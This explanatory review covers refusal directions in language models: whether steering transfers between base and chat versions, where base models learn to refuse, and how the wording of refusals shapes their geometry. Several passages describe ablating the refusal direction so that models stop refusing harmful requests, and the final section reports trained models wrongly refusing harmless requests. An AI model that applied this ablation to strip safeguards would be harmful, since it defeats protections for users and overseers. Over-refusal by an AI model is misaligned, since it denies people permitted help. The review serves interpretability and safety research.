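So the base version of Qwen had a direction that its chat version still depended on to refuse. The direction was much less effective at causing refusals of harmless prompts, which makes sense if chat training further trained the model to answer ordinary requests. Qwen was the smallest model in the comparison and the only one for which Du and colleagues used the same template in both versions. The activations used to compute its two directions therefore came from identical text, which may have made the directions more alike.

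*Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports a more controlled comparison, in which the researchers trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B themselves, using three post-training methods for each. In all nine cases, the refusal direction moved away from the base model's. Differences between companies' training recipes therefore can't be the only reason that base and chat directions diverge. These comparisons didn't test forward transfer by steering.

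### Why backward transfer can work when forward transfer fails

The studies appear to conflict mostly because they tested transfer in opposite directions. Kissane and colleagues steered base models, while Du and colleagues steered post-trained models with directions from the base model. Both studies used Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the conflict. Du and colleagues relied on Kissane and colleagues' results for the claim that refusal directions transfer backward, from post-trained to base models. Kissane and colleagues reported one forward removal test, in which the LLaMA 1 direction also failed in Vicuna.

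A simple example shows how both sets of results can be correct. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the base and chat models both refuse whenever the first is above 0.75. Harmless requests are at (0, 0) in both models. Harmful requests average (1, 0) in the chat model and (0.2, 0.98) in the base model. Subtracting the harmless average leaves these values unchanged, so they are also the two models' directions. Both directions have a length of about 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.2.

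The base model doesn't refuse most harmful requests because they are below the threshold. A few are above it, such as one at (0.8, 0.98). The table shows the effects of steering.

| Model and request | Starting activation | Steering | New activation | Refuses afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, harmless | (0, 0) | Add chat direction | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Chat model, harmless | (0, 0) | Add base direction | (0.2, 0.98) | No |
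| Base model, harmful | (0.8, 0.98) | Remove chat direction | (0, 0.98) | No |
| Base model, harmful | (0.8, 0.98) | Remove base direction | (0.58, −0.12) | No |
| Chat model, harmful | (1, 0) | Remove base direction | (0.96, −0.20) | Yes |

In the example, the base model responds to the chat direction on both tests, but the base direction barely affects the chat model, which matches what the two studies found in Gemma. Yet chat training hasn't changed the example's rule for refusing. It has only moved harmful requests further along the coordinate that controls refusal. Most of the base direction lies along the other coordinate, which has no effect on refusal, so adding the base direction moves the first coordinate by only 0.2.

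Removing the base direction stops the refusal in the base model but not in the chat model. The base activation lies largely along (0.2, 0.98), so removing that direction brings its first coordinate below the threshold. The chat activation at (1, 0) is nearly perpendicular to that direction, so the removal lowers its first coordinate by only 4%.

In this version of the example, adding the base direction moves a harmless request only to (0.2, 0.98), well below the threshold, but Kissane and colleagues could also make base models refuse by adding that direction. At four times the strength, the activation would be at (0.8, 3.92), and the model would refuse. This may partly explain their result, since they could adjust the strength. Du and colleagues added their directions at the original length.

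The base model might instead follow a different rule, such as refusing when the first coordinate plus 0.6 times the second is above 0.75. Adding the base direction then gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.98, or about 0.79, so the model refuses a harmless request even if the direction isn't scaled up. The chat direction still works in the base model, and the base direction still fails in the chat model, which uses only the first coordinate. Chat training would then have removed the second coordinate's effect on refusal, but the steering results would be much the same as if the rule had never changed.

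### Was the base direction a poor estimate?

In both versions of the example, the base direction is a poor indicator of what controls refusal in the chat model. This could happen in real models because the difference-in-means method sorts prompts by whether they are harmful, regardless of how the model responds. In Du and colleagues' test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused only 21% of harmful prompts, so the harmful average probably came mostly from prompts it didn't refuse. The problem is worse for the OLMo 2 1B base model, which rarely refused, and the method found no working direction for it.

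The effect of rare refusals is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. Suppose that a harmful request shifts the activation by H, and that refusing it adds a further shift R at right angles to H. If the model refuses a share p of harmful requests and no harmless ones, then

difference in means = H + pR

The refusal part has about a fifth of its full strength when p is 0.21 and nearly all of it when p is 0.98. So the base direction could consist mainly of H, even if refusing involved the same shift R in both versions.

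But this can't fully explain a very low cosine, because both directions include H. If H and R are the same in the two versions, the cosine is lowest when R is about 2.2 times as long as H. With the refusal part first, the base direction is then about (0.46, 1) and the chat direction (2.16, 1), and their cosine is still 0.76. Du and colleagues described the cosines between the base direction and the two post-trained ones as very low, so if the other assumptions hold, chat training must also have changed the harm signal, the refusal signal or both.

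The choice of token may account for some of the remaining difference. Du and colleagues computed the base direction for Llama 3.1 8B at the fourth-to-last token of the prompt and the Instruct direction at the last token. The base prompt ended with a line break and the assistant's label, so its fourth-to-last token was probably part of the user's request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a difference between those positions in chat models, so the low cosine in Llama could partly come from comparing a harm direction in the base model with a refusal direction in the Instruct model.

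This can't explain why forward transfer on the addition test was weak in Qwen and almost absent in Gemma, because Du and colleagues used the same layer and the last token in both versions of those models.

The directions were stable in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, so random variation in the prompts is a less likely cause of the mismatch. But a stable estimate of the difference between harmful and harmless requests may still be a poor estimate of what makes the model refuse. Comparing harmful requests that the base model refused with harmful requests that it didn't might give a better direction. If that direction steered the chat model well, the earlier failures of forward transfer would have been due to how the direction was measured.

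### A shared harm signal or a shared refusal mechanism

Even successful backward transfer has more than one explanation. The chat direction might capture a harm signal already present in the base model, a refusal mechanism already present there, or both. A shared harm signal would be enough to explain Arditi and colleagues' measurement. The steering results also require something in the base model that produces refusals, but the direction could act before that step by making requests look more harmful.

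The removal tests in Qwen and Gemma don't show which of these it is. If a base model's refusal depends on a harm signal, deleting either that signal or a later refusal signal would stop the refusal. Researchers could adapt the test that separated harm from refusal in chat models by adding the chat direction to a base model and asking the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. A base model would probably need example questions and answers to do this reliably.

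The addition tests can't settle it either, because steering can have a stronger effect than any natural signal. In Du and colleagues' test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful prompts, but it refused 59% of harmless prompts after they added its own harmful-minus-harmless direction. If steering had only made harmless prompts resemble ordinary harmful ones, the model should have refused close to 21% of them. One likely reason for the difference is that the researchers added the direction at every token, including each token of the answer as the model wrote it. High refusal rates under steering therefore don't show how strongly the base model normally connects harm with refusal.

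A direction can also have different associations in the two versions even when backward transfer works. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives an example involving personality. It steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with a direction associated with the assistant persona, taken from the chat versions. The base models completed the beginnings of self-descriptions that didn't say who was speaking, with 400 completions for each opening and steering strength.

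Steering towards the assistant tended to produce descriptions of helpful kinds of people. The researchers concluded that the chat models had mainly inherited the direction from helpful and harmless human characters, and that post-training had added other associations, such as being an AI. Refusal may have a similar history, with a base model's refusal direction coming from people who decline to take part in something wrong or who can't help, and post-training adding the chatbot's formal apology later. Incompetent refusals from LLaMA 1 are consistent with this, but the persona study didn't test refusal.

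### How far the evidence goes in each model

The case for a shared mechanism is strongest in Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The refusal direction from the chat version could both cause and stop refusals in the base version, and removing the base version's direction from the chat version had almost as large an effect as removing the chat version's own. These results are hard to explain if chat training replaced the mechanism.

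In Gemma 2 9B, refusal in the base version depended on the chat direction, but refusal in the chat version hardly depended on the base direction. Chat training may have strengthened an existing mechanism that the base direction captures poorly, or added a new one that still works when the old one is removed. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could remove the improved base direction (computed from refused and unrefused requests) from the chat model. If the model still refused nearly everything, a new mechanism would be more likely.

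There is less evidence of a shared mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. Forward transfer to Meta's chat version failed, and removing the base direction from the base model lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%, a change small enough to be due to chance. As in LLaMA 1, the direction could cause refusals, but the model's ordinary refusals didn't clearly depend on it. Du and colleagues did not report the backward test on this model. If removing the Instruct model's direction stopped the base model's refusals, that would suggest the base direction had been poorly estimated. If the base model kept refusing, its refusals would probably have a different cause from those of the chat version.

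## Whether the base models tested were really untuned

The evidence for a shared refusal mechanism is strongest in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and much weaker in LLaMA 1 7B. Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before ChatGPT existed, whereas Alibaba almost certainly included instructions paired with answers in Qwen 1.5's pre-training data. If a "base" model has already trained on an assistant's answers, its assistant-like refusals are unsurprising. The steering results would still be correct, but poor evidence of what a model learns from ordinary text.

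### Four ways in

Assistant behaviour can enter pre-training by at least four routes, and each predicts something different about refusals.

The best-known way a base model could pick up a chatbot's refusals is from web text in its training data. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and its users soon posted many of its answers online, where web crawlers collected them. A model that learned to refuse from these posts should use a chatbot's phrases, such as "As an AI language model", while a model trained only on text from before ChatGPT should refuse in other words or not at all.

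Developers also use chat models to write or rewrite training text. Synthetic mathematics problems should have little effect on refusals, but synthetic dialogues could pass on the refusals of the model that wrote them, even if all the web text in the corpus is old.

Some developers deliberately mix instruction data into pre-training. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines this as examples that pair an explicit task with a response showing the desired behaviour. Such data can change the refusal rate even if none of the responses is a refusal, because

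refusal rate = (share of requests that get a reply) × (share of replies that decline)

Suppose a base model replies to half of all harmful requests and treats the rest as text to continue. If 40% of its replies are refusals, its overall refusal rate is 20%. If instruction data raised the share of requests that get a reply to 95% and changed nothing else, the refusal rate would rise to 38%. The data would probably also change the share of replies that are refusals, which should fall if the examples answer every request helpfully and rise if they include refusals.

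The last route is filtering, which only removes data. Suppose a corpus has 100 conversations in which someone asks for help with a crime. The other person helps in 60, refuses in 20 and changes the subject in 20. A model that learned these frequencies would refuse 20% of the time. If a filter deletes 45 of the conversations where the person helps, 20 of the remaining 55 are refusals, and the rate rises to 36%. But a filter triggered by the request would delete refusals too, and the rate might not change. Filtering also doesn't explain why a model would sound like a chatbot.

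### Lawrence Chan's objection

In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one reader suspected that developers had given the base models some safety fine-tuning before release, and suggested testing Pythia, whose training is public. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, objected that neither Qwen 1.5 nor Gemma 2 was trained on unfiltered web text.

Chan's evidence on Qwen 1.5 came from its successor, Qwen2. Alibaba had used earlier Qwen models to filter Qwen2's training data and write some of it, and had also added instruction data. Chan thought this explained why the Qwen2 base models followed chat templates so reliably and scored about as well on benchmarks as their tuned versions. He wouldn't have been surprised if the same were true of Qwen 1.5. Google had removed unsafe text from Gemma 2's training data, and Chan guessed that this explained the model's refusals better than leaked ChatGPT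 answers did.

One of the post's authors agreed that they knew too little about how Alibaba and Google had trained the two models. The authors added this to the post's limitations, credited Chan, and acknowledged they learned of the issue only after publishing. But the same author maintained that LLaMA 1 7B "definitely seems to be" a pure base model.

LLaMA 1 was also a problem for Chan's explanation, as he had admitted from the start. He later withdrew his endorsement of his own comment because LLaMA 1's refusals strongly suggested to him "an artefact of training data", which he didn't identify. LLaMA 1 refused without any known instruction data or safety filter, so neither can be necessary for refusal. Chan still held that filtering and leaked chatbot text plausibly explain much of why newer base models follow instructions better and refuse more eloquently.

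The refusal rates fit this narrower claim. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, and the average for all three models was 48%, so Qwen and Gemma together must also have averaged about half. Whatever their developers added or removed didn't noticeably raise their combined refusal rate above LLaMA 1's. Their wording did differ, as Qwen and Gemma often sounded like chat models while LLaMA 1 was blunt. With only three models, which also differ in size and ability, this evidence is suggestive at best.

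Commenters also disagreed about what "base" means. One argued that a model trained on filtered data, with some instruction data added late, is still "trained to predict the next word on the internet". Someone replied that the dispute was only about whether the words came from the internet. For Gemma 2 9B, it is also doubtful that the model was trained to predict the next word.

### What the developers reported

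The table shows how far the developers' own reports support each route in the four models that Kissane and colleagues tested.

| Base model | Web text from after ChatGPT | Learning from another model's output | Instruction data | Filtering of unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | No | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Almost none | None reported | None reported | General quality filter only |
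| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Probably | Unclear | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Gemma 2 9B | Probably | Yes, from a larger model's predictions | None reported | Yes |

The evidence that Qwen 1.5 was trained on instruction data is stronger than Chan's comment suggests, because the original Qwen was too. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Qwen Technical Report* that they had included "high-quality instruction data" in its pre-training. They also used models to identify offensive or inappropriate web pages. In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) described adding multi-task instruction data to Qwen2, as in "previous Qwen models". Qwen 1.5 came between the two, and the Qwen team's model card calls it "the beta version of Qwen2", so it probably had instruction data as well.

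The evidence that Qwen 1.5 was trained on synthetic text is weaker. The Qwen2 report lists synthetic text among the improvements over the data for Qwen and Qwen 1.5, so Qwen 1.5 may have had little or none.

It is also unclear whether the instruction data taught Qwen 1.5 to refuse. Bai and colleagues added their instruction data because earlier research had found that it improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, and they deleted examples that overlapped with their benchmarks, so they were apparently thinking of test scores rather than safety. Such data would help explain why the Qwen 1.5 base model worked with its chat template unchanged. It would explain the refusals only if some of the examples were refusals, or if it made the model reply more often and so gave it more opportunities to refuse.

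*Gemma* (2024), the report on the first generation, states that Google used both simple rules and trained classifiers to filter out harmful or low-quality content. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes the same techniques and says they were meant to make harmful content less likely from the "pre-trained and fine-tuned checkpoints". So Google intended to make the base model safer, but by removing text from the training data rather than by adding refusals.

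Chan thought that Gemma 2's base models had not trained on synthetic data from larger models. That may be true of the text, but Google trained the 9B model by distillation. In ordinary pre-training, the model learns from the one token that actually came next. In distillation, a larger "teacher" model reads the same text, and the smaller "student" learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. At each position, the student minimizes

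loss = −Σ P_teacher(x) log P_student(x)

where the sum runs over all tokens x. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Suppose a document contains a harmful request and an answer that begins with "First". Ordinary training would make "First" more likely. With distillation, if the teacher gives "First" a probability of 50% and "Sorry" 30%, the student learns to give "Sorry" 30% too, even though the word isn't in the document. A base model can therefore pick up a tendency to refuse from text that contains no refusals, if its teacher has that tendency.

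Whether the 9B model learned to refuse through distillation depends on its teacher, which Google described only as a large language model. The teacher was probably a 27B model, because the report compares one of its experiments to "our target distillation from 27B to 9B". Google trained Gemma 2 27B without distillation, so counting refusals in the 27B base model would be a useful check. If it refuses as often as the 9B model under the same template, distillation is not needed to explain the 9B model's refusals, and the filtered text becomes a more likely source.

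LLaMA 1's data are much easier to date. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that 67% of the training mixture came from web crawls made between 2017 and 2020, 15% from C4, an older cleaned-up web collection, and 4.5% from copies of Wikipedia made between June and August 2022. The other 13.5% was code, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The paper gives no dates for these, but it appeared in February 2023, so ChatGPT's answers could have been online for three months at most. Leaked answers can't plausibly explain why the model refused half of all harmful requests.

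LLaMA 1's data was filtered to some extent, though. Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize pages that Wikipedia cites as references and discarded crawled pages that didn't resemble them. They did this for quality, but pages explaining how to commit crimes are probably rare among Wikipedia's references, so the filter may have removed some of the same material that Google removed on purpose.

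Pythia is the clearest case because its developers trained it on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection that *The Pile* (2021) introduced nearly two years before ChatGPT. When one of the authors reported that Pythia 12B also refused some harmful requests, a sceptical reader answered that this "changes my mind somewhat". The result also puzzled the reader, who found no such refusals in the Pile and saw nothing in its filtering that would add them.

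### Base models since 2025

Instruction data are now a documented part of pre-training for several models, usually near the end. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) measured their effect by continuing training from one checkpoint in two ways, one with only natural text and the other with 7% instruction data as well. The instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, by about seven points, enough to change the order of models on public leaderboards.

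The developers released two base models, "Pure" without instruction data and "Boost" with it, so that others could take the difference into account. Testing both models for refusal would answer much of Chan's question directly. The MMLU result alone is not enough to answer it, because a model may get better at exam questions without becoming more likely to decline a request.

Even a small amount of instruction data in pre-training can change a model's behaviour. In *UltraBERT* (2026), instruction data made up only 2.5% of the pre-training mixture, yet the model could follow instructions to some extent without examples in the prompt. UltraBERT fills in missing words, so the result may not carry over exactly to models that continue text.

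The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so we can see what such data consist of. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a base model that goes through a midtraining stage on a special mix of data. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, that mix included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a large collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. FLAN made up about 17% of the smaller samples the developers drew from the mix and 11% of the largest.

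FLAN consists of tasks such as translating a sentence or answering a question about a passage. They teach a model to do as asked, and there is little reason to expect them to include refusals of harmful requests. For the next generation, *Olmo 3*, the developers also included Tülu 3 SFT data, which made up 1.1% of the 100-billion-token midtraining mix, alongside 5% FLAN. Training on the Tülu data made Llama 3.1 8B refuse nearly every harmful prompt in Du and colleagues' test.

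The base version of OLMo 3 had therefore already trained on about 1.1 billion tokens from a dataset that is very effective at training models to refuse. Orgad and colleagues found that refusals and warnings rose from 33% to 45% during its midtraining, and part of that rise may have come from chat training on the Tülu data. But the rate was already 33% before midtraining, so the Tülu data can't account for most of the 45%. The midtraining mix also contained synthetic mathematics and much else, and nobody has repeated the stage without the Tülu data to see whether the 12-point rise disappears.

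Reports from developers that don't publish their data are less informative. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes synthetic text in pre-training and trillions of tokens that an earlier Qwen model had cleaned up. Yet *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, which the paper attributes to the template's special markers. Qwen 1.5 didn't have this problem, so a newer base model isn't always closer to a chat model, at least in how it handles the format. These reports also don't explain the Qwen3.5 base model's 97.5% refusal rate.

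*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) again describes safety filtering and distillation, this time for the whole family. Because every Gemma 3 base model was distilled, none can serve as the undistilled comparison that Gemma 2 27B provides.

"Filtering" can also mean different things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, lists pre-training filtering as part of its safety work. The filters removed sexual and other unsuitable content and personal information, and the developers left filters for individual harms to future versions. Removing pornography and phone numbers would hardly affect how a model answers a question about explosives, so a developer's statement that it filtered its data for safety is not enough reason to expect more refusals.

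### Counting a chatbot's phrases

If base models learned to refuse from chatbot answers on the web, chatbot phrases should be common in pre-training text. Šekrst (2026) counted some of these phrases for *Who Put the I in AI?*. The paper is about how models come to describe themselves, in particular why they deny being conscious, but its counts are some of the best evidence available on how much chatbot text has leaked into pre-training data.

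She searched the Pile, which has 383 billion tokens by her count, and Dolma v1.7, a more recent collection of 2.6 trillion tokens that includes some chatbot transcripts. She then searched the SFT and preference mixtures used to post-train OLMo 2. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | SFT mixture | Preference mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
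| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

"As an AI language model" never appears in the Pile. It appears 742 times in Dolma and 1,737 times in the SFT mixture, although Dolma is about 4,000 times larger. The phrase is therefore nearly ten thousand times as frequent in the SFT mixture as in Dolma. Šekrst had to estimate the size of the SFT mixture, and other reasonable estimates would put the phrase's rate there anywhere from about 2,400 to 2,900, which would not change the conclusion.

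Her model tests gave similar results. She put questions such as "Are you conscious?" to Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 1B at many points in their pre-training. The OLMo 2 base model spoke as an AI in 0.8% of its answers when she used a plain question-and-answer format. It did so much more often in fiction, and prompts that began a story about a chatbot produced 74% of the 765 cases she found across all formats. Only 62 of Pythia's 42,500 continuations seemed to have an AI speaking in the first person, and after reading them she judged all 62 to be accidental.

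Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to pick up a chatbot's denials from the web. To test this, she gave it the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. At the end of the main pre-training stage, the base model gave "access" 96% and "feelings" 0.1%. After SFT, "feelings" had risen to 25%. She attributes the high probability of "access" in the base model to ordinary English, where people often write that they don't have access to something.

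The result barely changed at eight later checkpoints, after up to 47 billion further tokens. If that training used the family's usual midtraining mix, about a sixth of it was FLAN, and instruction data of that kind apparently taught the model little about how a chatbot describes itself. The Tülu data in OLMo 3 could have a much larger effect. If the phrase is as common in that data as in Šekrst's SFT mixture, the 1.1 billion Tülu tokens in midtraining contained it roughly 2,900 times, compared with about 1,100 times in all four trillion tokens of OLMo 2's main pre-training stage.

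This evidence bears on refusal only indirectly, because Šekrst didn't count refusals or give the models harmful requests. A corpus could contain almost no sentences with "As an AI language model" and many with "I can't help you with that". She also notes that Dolma v1.7 is only a stand-in for OLMo 2's training data. Nobody outside Alibaba and Google can count phrases in the data for Qwen 1.5 or Gemma 2.

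The prompt format also affects how often a model speaks as an AI. Šekrst gave the base models plain text, whereas refusal studies usually label the speaker "assistant". The SFT model spoke as an AI in 31% of its continuations with its chat template, but in 7% without it. An "assistant" label might make a base model speak as an AI more often, much as her chatbot stories did. Base models therefore probably speak as chatbots more often in refusal tests than the 0.8% in her plain-text tests.

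Still, the counts make it less likely that OLMo 2 learned to refuse from chatbot answers on the web. If it had, it should also have learned the phrases that accompany those answers, and it mostly hadn't. The 1B base model rarely refused either, according to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. In that model, refusals and chatbot phrases became common only with SFT.

### Refusing without a chatbot to copy

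Pythia and LLaMA 1 refused some harmful requests without having seen ChatGPT's answers. Llama 2 7B, whose knowledge ends in September 2022, apparently did too, according to the correspondence that Kissane and colleagues cite. These models must have learned to refuse from something other than ChatGPT's answers.

The most obvious possible source of the refusals is text written by people. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists film subtitles, chat logs from technical support channels, comments from the forum Hacker News, and emails that investigators obtained from the energy company Enron. People turn one another down in all of these. Fictional machines refuse requests too. In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL 9000 apologizes to an astronaut while refusing to let him back into the ship. Šekrst also found 138 passages in the Pile that report what a chatbot or an AI answered, so the dataset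 included some examples of machines replying to people.

The reader who searched the Pile for refusals like Pythia's, however, found none and doubted that a person would write such a thing. That is a fair point about the exact wording, but a language model can produce a sentence it has never seen. Apologies are common, and so are statements that someone can't or won't do something. Qi and colleagues' experiment also showed that base models reliably continue a refusal once it has begun. None of this explains why a harmful request makes them begin one.

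Another reader's answer was that assistants often refuse instructions, particularly harmful ones, so a model that predicts what an assistant would do next should predict a refusal. The model would still have to learn how assistants behave from human text, but the word "assistant" would trigger the refusal. Someone could test this by giving a base model the same harmful requests and changing only the speaker's label, from "assistant" to "librarian", "accomplice" or "henchman". If the accomplice refused as often as the assistant, the label would have little effect. In the closest test so far, a description of a polite AI assistant sharply raised Pythia's refusal rate, but that description added much more than a label.

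That leaves refusals that claim incapacity. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the post, guessed that base models refuse so much because replies like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common online. He thought this fitted LLaMA 1's frequent incompetent refusals. Šekrst's control phrases give his guess some support. "I don't have access" appears about 28,000 times in the Pile and "I don't have time" about 87,000 times. Most of these are probably not answers to requests, but they show that a model trained without chatbot data has still seen a lot of text in which people say they can't do something.

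Inability to answer doesn't easily explain, on its own, why the base models refused harmful requests so much more often than harmless ones, unless the harmful ones were also much harder. The gap is easier to explain if the models were predicting how a human assistant would reply, but that gives no particular reason for them to claim not to know the answer. Both explanations could apply to the same reply, since people also claim not to know things to get out of awkward requests.

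## Experiments that change the training

Researchers can't tell which part of training causes refusal by comparing finished models, because the models differ in too many ways. LLaMA 1 7B had almost no chatbot text in its training data and Qwen 1.5 0.5B probably had some, but the two also differ in size, age and developer. Researchers can avoid this problem by training copies of one model identically except for a single change. If one copy then refuses more often than the others, by more than chance would explain, the change is the cause.

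*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* trained its own model variants for a similar reason. Ready-made chat models learn to refuse harmful requests and unanswerable questions at different stages and from different data, so a difference between the two kinds of refusal might come from that training rather than from how refusal works. Models that learned to refuse harmful requests first and unanswerable questions second lost much of their general ability, while models trained in the opposite order kept it.

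### One model at five stages

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets compared five published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model, the model after a round of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the final Instruct model. He computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer of each checkpoint, then removed it and counted refusals again.

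The base model refused few of the 60 harmful prompts, and this method found no direction that controlled those refusals. All four later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt. From SFT onward, the direction at every layer was similar to the final model's. DPO and reinforcement learning therefore mostly kept the direction present after SFT, although removing it lowered refusals much more in the later checkpoints.

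A working refusal direction appeared somewhere between the base and SFT checkpoints, so in a loose sense SFT created it. But Labunets warns that the checkpoints differ in their data, training objectives, number of updates and optimization details. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the refusals in the SFT data from the effects of the dialogue format or further training in general. He also notes that the base model could have another refusal mechanism that his method missed.

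*Beyond Shallow Alignment* comes closer to isolating one cause because it applied three training methods to each base model. The resulting refusal directions also diverged. Those from SFT and ORPO, a preference method, stayed more similar to each other than either was to the direction from a variant called Ra-SFT. So the final direction depends partly on the training method, even when the base model is the same.

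### Why refusals that begin alike share a direction

Chat models often open their refusals with the same few words. Labunets argues that this repetition helps explain why a single direction can control so many refusals.

Each token in a model's vocabulary has an output vector, and the model scores a token by taking the dot product of that vector with the last layer's activation. Training on a refusal makes its first token, r, more likely. The most direct way to do so is to push the activation along

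push = w_r − Σ p_k w_k

where w_k is the output vector of token k and p_k is the probability the model currently gives it. The sum is the average output vector, weighted by the model's own predictions. If every refusal in the training data opens with "I", then w_r is the same each time. Unless the other term cancels it, the pushes for different requests largely agree. With varied openings, they spread out.

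Training changes weights rather than activations, so the formula is only a guide to its effect. Labunets therefore measured the actual effect by taking a tiny training step on one example, recording how the activation changed, and undoing the step. In a middle layer, steps on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction. Steps on random English words, or on answers the model gave with the direction removed, moved them the opposite way.

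He made these measurements in the Instruct model, which already had a refusal direction. The measurements show that refusal training pushes along this direction once it exists, but they are weaker evidence about how SFT first produced it.

To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, Labunets uses the stable rank. For a matrix M with one vector in each row, it is

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries. The denominator is the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction. If all the rows point the same way, the whole sum lies along one direction and the stable rank is 1. A matrix with two rows of equal length at right angles has a stable rank of 2.

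Now take a matrix with a row for each refusal in the training data and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. Labunets proves that for N refusals,

stable rank = N / (number of refusals with the most common opening)

Each row contains a single 1, so the squared entries add up to N and the columns are orthogonal. A single direction can therefore capture at most the number of 1s in the fullest column.

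If 80 refusals all share one opening, the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. If they are split equally among 16 openings, each opening appears five times and the stable rank is 80/5 = 16. If 65 begin with "I" and the other 15 each begin differently, there are still 16 openings, but the stable rank is only 80/65, or about 1.2. A few unusual refusals in a large dataset would therefore barely change the stable rank.

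### Does variety spread refusal out?

The lemma describes the training answers, so Labunets had to test whether their variety also appears in the activations. On sets of 60 prompts, the activations for harmful requests had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 after subtracting the average activation for harmless requests.

He then chose groups of 80 harmful requests so that each group's refusals in a public dataset had between 1 and 16 different openings. Groups with more openings had less concentrated activations, and removing the refusal direction affected them somewhat less. But the requests also differed between groups, so these results may be due to the groups with more openings covering more varied topics.

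Labunets avoided this problem by keeping the requests fixed in a training experiment. He trained copies of the Instruct model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. He compared the copies at the first point where each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was higher and removing the direction prevented fewer refusals. Across all of training, the largest drop in the refusal rate from removing the direction was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

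This is good evidence that the wording of refusals affects how much they depend on one direction, though the test was narrow, with only 40 questions and one small model. The copies also inherited a refusal direction from earlier training, so they may have partly reused it. Stable rank also doesn't explain every difference in how models respond to removing the direction. It was similar in the SFT checkpoint and the later ones, but removing the direction prevented far fewer refusals in the SFT checkpoint.

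The result suggests why removing the refusal direction failed in LLaMA 1 7B. A model that learned to refuse from people's writing would have seen refusals that began in many different ways, so its own refusals might depend on several directions. The Qwen and Gemma base models, in which removal worked, often sounded like chatbots. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but one could test the explanation by measuring the stable rank of LLaMA 1's activations on requests it refuses.

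### Teaching base models different styles of refusal

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B), varying only the style of the refusals in the training data. They trained each model on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. Most of the original safe replies were a stock refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim made versions of the replies with both parts, with only the statement, and with only the reason.

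They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look alarming, such as how to blow up a balloon. XSTest-Safe and OKTest are both sets of these harmless requests. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied after each kind of training.

| Safe replies in training | Harmful requests (AdvBench) | XSTest-Safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal statement and reason | 2% | 39% | 41% |
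| Fixed refusal statement only | 3% | 48% | 44% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 2% | 44% | 46% |
| One of 15 refusal statements and reason | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% | 60% |

All five versions refused almost all of the AdvBench requests, but they differed widely in their treatment of harmless ones. The stock statement made the model refuse many more harmless requests, and varying its wording only partly reduced the increase. "Thank you for asking!" raised wrong refusals nearly as much, although it has nothing to do with refusing. Repeating any fixed opening seems to encourage a model to react to surface features of a request. This fits with Labunets's emphasis on repetition, but Kim and Kim counted wrongly refused requests and did not test whether refusal depended on one direction.

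In another experiment, the refusal statement appeared only in replies to requests containing a chosen word, such as "kill" or "shoot". Compliance with harmless questions containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72% when "shoot" was the chosen word, but stayed at 88% or more when another word was chosen. The effect was less clear for "money". Compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when another word was chosen.

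The models also needed very little training. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused between 21% and 47.5% of harmful requests in earlier studies, and training on 256 examples was enough to make it refuse nearly all of them. So few examples can't have taught the model what kinds of request are harmful. It must already have been able to recognize most of them, and the training taught it to refuse them.

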